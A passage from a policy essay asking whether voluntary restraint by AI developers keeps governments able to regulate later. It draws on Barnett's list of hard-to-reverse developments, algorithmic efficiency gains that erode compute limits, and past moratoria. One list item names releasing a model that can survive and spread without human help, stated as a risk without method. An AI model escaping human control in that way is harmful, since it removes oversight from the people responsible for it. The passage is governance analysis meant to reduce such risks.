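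The surveys give some reason for optimism. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* accepts that most technologies never face bans or crushing regulation, but finds several that have stalled worldwide for about 50 years without a global police state. It argues that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread, because innovation depends on a few places with the right skills and money, while copying doesn't. Regulators were responsible for much of the restraint in these cases. Geoengineering is the closest to proactive restraint, since no law explicitly forbids it, but it was also at an early stage. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo would work as well in AI, where many people have already built careers.

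### Does private restraint keep public choices open?

Early restraint could be valuable even if it doesn't last, provided it leaves governments able to decide later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines how they could lose that ability. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. He imagines an agreement in which states ban training above a set amount of computing power, move AI chips into monitored data centres and verify one another's compliance. He lists fifteen developments that could make such an agreement much harder or impossible, and rates how difficult each would be to reverse.

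Barnett rates five of the fifteen as almost impossible to reverse:

- continued progress in algorithms
- new methods that need far less computing power, or that make models more capable by running them for longer
- training a catastrophically dangerous model
- releasing such a model
- releasing a model that can survive and spread without human help.

He writes for governments and doesn't ask what companies could achieve by holding back. But all five depend heavily on what AI developers do, whereas chip smuggling and refusals to allow inspections depend mostly on states. Developers therefore have a lot of control over the changes that governments would find hardest to undo.

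Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors have a good chance of finding, but a few chips are enough to run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no government can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy of a model. By this reasoning, Anthropic preserved less by withholding a finished model than it would have by not training it. This is a serious drawback of training and testing a model before deciding whether to release it, an approach that otherwise looks like a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma.

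Progress in algorithms weakens any limit on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, or 9 to 3,600 over two years. Matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take about 10²⁵ at the slow rate or 3 × 10²² at the fast one, so a ban set at 10²⁶ operations would no longer cover it. A developer can slow this a little by keeping its most efficient methods secret.

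One company can't keep the choice open by itself, though, because a single rival can close it by training or releasing a dangerous model. Governments also may not use the time they get. When Amazon stopped police use of its face comparison tool in June 2020, it said it hoped a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules" (Fortune, 2020), but Congress passed no such law.

Private restraint can even make legislation less likely. Berg lists avoiding "restrictive national legislation" among the benefits of the scientists' approach. The approach worked well for recombinant DNA, but the moratorium partly replaced a public decision. This risk is greater when the opportunity to legislate is brief. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work on the years after the Second World War, when great powers seriously discussed international control of nuclear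 technology but failed to agree. One of its lessons is that a powerful new technology can briefly make ambitious rules politically possible, though most such proposals fail. If alarm about AI creates a similar opportunity, a company that calms the public with a short pause could help end that opportunity.

Anthropic's scaling policy made legislation more likely, though the laws left out the policy's provision for a pause. Barnett thinks governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Developers have the same problem, since they can't know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it.
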